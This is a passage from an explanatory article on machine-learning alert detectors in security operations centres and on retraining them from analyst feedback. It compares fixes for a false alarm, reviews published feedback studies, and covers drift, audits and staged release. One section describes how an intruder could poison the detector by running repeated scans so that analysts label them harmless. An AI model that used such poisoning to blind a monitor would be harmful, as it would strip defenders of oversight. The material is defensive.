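5. **Change.** The maintainer alters the model, its features or its training data.
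6. **Test.** The maintainer runs the new version on held-back data, meaning past events that played no part in the change.
7. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one.
8. **Monitoring.** The team looks for missed attacks and new kinds of false alarm, which start the next round.

From the verdict, the maintainer learns only that the score was too high. The analyst's reason is more useful here because it helps explain the error. Both features were correct, since a scan took place and came from inside the network, so the model was missing a fact that the analyst knew.

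The maintainers whom Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed at Sandia had a routine for reviewing wrong predictions and edge cases one at a time, which the main maintainer repeated every week or month. Analysts and support staff pointed out some of these cases, and the maintainer found others by searching the data. The maintainers then determined the true label, sometimes by redoing the whole investigation or asking colleagues. Like the analysts, they relied on information from outside the model, such as the file itself. Finally, they decided whether the case would improve the model and should be in the training set.

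That last decision matters because a correctly labeled event can still be a poor training example. A year of Sunday scans would add 52 nearly identical events from one machine. Maintainers who add mostly unusual cases also change the share of attacks in the training data, which can distort the model's base score and therefore its probabilities.

### Four ways to stop the false alarm

The maintainer could relabel the scans as harmless and retrain the model, drop a feature, silence alerts from the scanner's subnet (its section of the network), or add a feature for registered scanners. Each would stop the Sunday alert. The table shows what would happen if an intruder took over another machine on the same subnet and scanned the network from there.

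| Change | Company's scanner | Intruder on a neighbouring machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62, alert | 0.62, alert |
| Relabel and retrain | 0.49, no alert | 0.49, no alert |
| Drop "internal source" | 0.31, no alert | 0.31, no alert |
| Silence the subnet | 0.62, no alert | 0.62, no alert |
| Add "registered scanner" (−3.0) | 0.08, no alert | 0.62, alert |

The first three changes hide the intruder. The figure for retraining assumes that the training data contained 53 internal port scans, 33 of them attacks, and that the model's score equals that share. Adding fourteen scans labelled "harmless" lowers the score from 0.62 (33/53) to 0.49 (33/67), and a weekly scanner produces that many in about three months. The labels are all correct, but the model has no input that separates the scanner from its neighbour, so lowering the scanner's score lowers the neighbour's equally.

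Dropping "internal source" has the same effect. Silencing the subnet is worse, because it also hides alerts that have nothing to do with scanning.

The "registered scanner" feature gives the model the fact that the analyst looked up. The scanner's total falls to −2.5, or 0.08, while the neighbour's score stays the same. Unlike an exemption, the feature still allows other evidence to raise the scanner's score. If an intruder took over the scanner and it contacted a known malicious address, which adds 4.0, the total would be 1.5, or 0.82, and the analyst would get an alert. An intruder who used the scanner only to scan would still go unnoticed, though the maintainer could limit the feature to the scheduled hours.

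The feature also depends on an accurate register. If the company retires the scanner and gives its address to a laptop, the −3.0 will apply to the laptop. The maintainer should also limit how negative the weight can become. If no registered scanner in the training data was ever part of an attack, ordinary fitting would keep lowering the weight until the feature became an exemption.

### Systems that learned from analysts' verdicts

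Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues (2016), in *AI 2*, built a system that retrains every day. Three outlier detectors, which need no labels, score how unusual each user's behaviour is. A random forest trained on analysts' earlier verdicts predicts which users are attackers. The outlier detectors and the random forest each pick half of the day's cases, and the analyst labels each case as normal or as a type of attack.

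A 12-week simulation tested the AI2 system on 3.6 billion log lines from a web platform, with 318 reported attacks linked to users. The analyst could check 100 cases a day.

| Method | Attacks found (of 318) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection alone | 42 | 13% |
| With feedback, no labels at the start | 143 | 45% |
| With feedback, 28 days of labels at the start | 211 | 66% |

Analyst feedback took several weeks to improve detection. With 200 cases a day, the system with feedback and outlier detection alone each caught 13 per cent of attacks in the first week, and the system with feedback did slightly worse in weeks 2 and 3. By week 12 it caught 87 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for outlier detection alone.

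Veeramachaneni and colleagues also report a fivefold cut in false positives, but they compare a list of 200 cases a day with one of 1,000. With lists of equal length, the two methods had almost the same false-positive rate, because attacks were so rare that nearly every case on either list was harmless. Feedback helped by putting more of the attacks on the list. The reported rates also imply that the test covered about 4,500 users a day, although the platform had hundreds of thousands, among whom the same attacks would be harder to find.

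*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) uses analysts' verdicts to adjust the outlier detector itself. The detector combines many simple measures of how unusual an event is, at first with equal weights. After the analyst labels the top-ranked event anomalous or normal, the method changes the weights so that known anomalies rank near the top and known normal events rank lower, while keeping the weights close to their starting values. It beat the same detector without feedback on every benchmark dataset. A version of AI2 built for comparison did better on some small datasets but poorly on the largest, where it had difficulty finding its first true anomalies within 100 questions to the analyst.

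A year later, Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats events as unusual if a few splits separate them from the rest. Feedback sometimes doubled the number of true anomalies found. Only one of the eight datasets concerned network attacks.

In *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018) tested simpler versions on a more realistic security problem. A red team, which plays the attacker in an exercise, attacked three computers over several days. The computers each had between 78,000 and 372,000 processes, files and network connections, and 42 to 51 of these were part of the attack. The table shows how many items the analyst had to check, on average, to find the first malicious one.

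| Computer | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 |
| 2 | 62 | 8 |
| 3 | 41 | 21 |

The analysts in these three studies were simulations that always gave the correct label, so the results show how much a detector could learn from perfect feedback. *SNAD* (2026) describes astronomers who use the method of Das and colleagues with human experts to find unusual objects, but astronomy, unlike security, has no opponent who gains from a wrong label.

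The security company FireEye collected this kind of feedback from working analysts. Sopan, Berninger and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Machine Learning Model for the SOC*, presented a model built with analysts' input. Sopan, in *Interpretation of Threat Prediction Model for SOC Analysts*, describes a random forest that classifies each alert as malicious or benign. The analyst sees the verdict with its score, the features the model used for that alert, and the main features across all alerts. Analysts who disagree can write a comment, and the company's data scientists use the comments to improve the model. Sopan reports that analysts liked the tool but gives no figures on the number of comments, the number that led to changes, or any gain in the model's accuracy.

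Other companies collect labels as a by-product of triage. Sophos' *That escalated quickly* (2021) describes a model with more than 200 features that ranks and suppresses alerts, trained on the labels analysts produce during investigations. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents a supervised system that can also make some triage decisions for analysts. Collecting labels this way takes no extra time from analysts, but a label alone does not explain why the analyst chose it.

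### Correcting the explanation as well as the verdict

When an analyst objects to an explanation, the maintainer has to work out what is wrong, because different faults need different repairs.

| Analyst's objection | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "This did not happen" | The log data are wrong, or the explanation misreports the input | The log processing or the explanation software |
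| "This is true but irrelevant" | The model has learned an artefact of its training data, or the explanation credits a feature the model does not use | The model's features or data, or the explanation method |
| "This is true but something is missing" | The model lacks a local fact | Add the fact as a feature, or show it beside the alert |

Dropping a feature can be the right way to fix an artefact, like those technical tests have found in many detectors, but it was the wrong fix for the scanner. When an analyst objects that a feature is irrelevant, the maintainer should first test whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If SHAP attributes importance to a feature that the model ignores, retraining would change a model that was working properly. An additive model avoids this problem.

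Researchers have studied feedback on explanations much less than feedback on verdicts. Siddiqui and colleagues left it to future work in 2018, and in 2022 Nyre-Yu and colleagues were still asking how analysts could improve explanations without interrupting the analysts' work. *ContextBuddy* learns from a related signal, the extra facts that analysts request during an investigation. Its developers trained it on simulated analysts, which started with a few features of an alert, asked for more, and then classified the alert. A tool trained this way can learn what to display next, but not that a displayed reason was wrong.

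### When normal behaviour changes

A model can also become wrong because the behaviour it learned has changed, a change called drift. Das, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, give the example of a detector that counts logins outside business hours. Once staff work from home, this count may no longer be informative and may produce many false positives. Their method tests whether incoming data still resemble the earlier data and updates parts of the detector when they do not. On a continuous stream, it did about as well as a version that had all the data at once.

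*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which analysts use their own screens to add or correct labels in a shared store of events. Every day, the system measures the model's accuracy on the whole store. If average accuracy across the classes falls below 90 per cent, the system trains new models and puts them into use.

Old events can hide drift from this check. Suppose that in each class the model gets 97 per cent of 1,000 older events right, but only 30 per cent of 100 recent ones. Overall accuracy is 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent, so the system does not retrain, although the model is wrong about most new events. After retraining, the check also covers events the model has just learned from, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A separate score for the most recent labels would reveal drift sooner.

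Experts' rules can also keep a model up to date. In the design that *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) examines, unusual logins that fit no known attack go to experts, who may write a new rule. The rules label more data, and the model retrains with more categories. According to the paper, improvement over repeated rounds is expected but has not been demonstrated, and the loop can reinforce its own mistakes if experts mislabel the alerts they dismiss.

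### How the loop can teach the wrong lesson

Labels exist only for alerts that the detector raised. In the earlier example of 100,000 events a day, the SOC would have labels for the 100 false alerts and the nine attacks that the detector caught, but not for the tenth attack. Retraining on alerts alone will not teach the model to catch that attack. Many training sets also treat unlabelled events as harmless. Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that unreported attacks counted as legitimate activity in their data. Suppressing alerts widens the gap. Once the SOC suppresses alerts from the scanner's subnet, nobody gets an alert that could expose the mistake, and the SOC's records show only that false alarms have fallen.

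The reasons analysts give are also unreliable. Moosmann's analysts named the actual cause in only 39 per cent of their explanations for correct decisions, so a maintainer who turned every written reason into a feature would often build the wrong one.

When analysts follow a model's advice, their verdicts become labels that seem to confirm it. If a SOC trained a model on verdicts like those in Bono's trial, 46 of every 100 phishing emails that the agent missed would be labelled "harmless" in the training data, compared with 17 if the analysts had worked without AI.

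This also distorts the model's apparent accuracy. With the rates in the earlier reliance table, analysts would agree with the model on 825 of 1,000 alerts without an explanation and on 935 with the persuasive explanation. A SOC that measured accuracy by agreement would see it rise from 82.5 to 93.5 per cent, although only the display had changed. Sandia's maintainers look for falling error counts and rising model confidence from one version to the next, and both can improve if analysts stop noticing errors.

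Attackers can exploit analyst feedback. In the scanner example, 14 "harmless" labels were enough to push internal port scans below the threshold. An intruder who controls one machine could run 14 scans, do nothing else, and hope that analysts close the alerts as harmless. If they do, and the maintainer retrains the model on those labels, the next scan raises no alert. The intruder does not need access to the model or its training data.

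Explanations can help attackers choose what to imitate. Nadeem and colleagues include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, among the offensive uses of explanations. They note that attackers and legitimate users read explanations in much the same way, so organisations have to restrict who sees them. Ndichu and colleagues describe the feedback loop in SOCs as only partly realised. They report no auditable feedback interface that also keeps suppression from drifting and stops attackers from creating blind spots.

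### Audits, second reviews and staged release

To find attacks that raised no alert, someone has to check events that the detector did not flag. Purely random checks are slow when attacks are rare. In the example above, the detector misses one attack among about 99,900 unflagged events each day. An analyst who checked 100 of these events at random each day would find a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. At five minutes per event, the checks would take more than eight hours a day.

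Checking more of the suspicious events helps find missed attacks. Suppose half of the missed attacks score just below the threshold, in a band of 1,000 events a day. Checking 100 of these events a day would find a missed attack about every 20 days. Because this is one event in ten, each attack found represents about ten in the band. Attacks with very low scores would still be missed, so some checks should still be drawn at random from all events. AI2 does something similar by using outlier detectors to choose half of each day's cases, so analysts can label attacks that the trained model would rank low.

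Second reviews catch wrong labels before they reach the model, especially if the second analyst sees neither the detector's verdict nor the first analyst's. If analysts' mistakes were independent, then at the rates in Bono's trial, two analysts working without AI would both miss about 3 per cent of the planted phishing emails, and two who saw a wrong AI verdict would both miss about 21 per cent. Some emails fool almost everyone, so real mistakes are not independent and both figures are too low.

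Few SOCs could review every alert twice, but they could do a second review of the labels that are about to change the model, which for the scanner means 14 labels. A maintainer who sees that all 14 came from one machine can count them as a single case, which also makes flooding the feedback loop from one machine less effective. If the reviewers cannot settle the label, they can leave the case out of the training set.

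Held-back test data works best when it is more recent than the training data. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting by date, for example training on the first 70 per cent of alerts and testing on the rest, and reporting how performance changes over time. A random split would put nearly identical Sunday scans in both the training and test sets.

The maintainer can then run the new version silently beside the old one and review every alert that only the old version raises. This stage should include a planted test, such as a colleague running a port scan from the machine next to the scanner. The relabelled model, the model without "internal source" and the version with the subnet silenced would all fail to raise an alert for that scan.

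If the new version passes, the team can release it to one part of the network first and keep the old version ready to revert to. Replaying past attacks is a useful last check, but a small set of them cannot show that the model is safe. Even if the new version catches all 33 past scanning attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, and higher for attacks unlike those 33.
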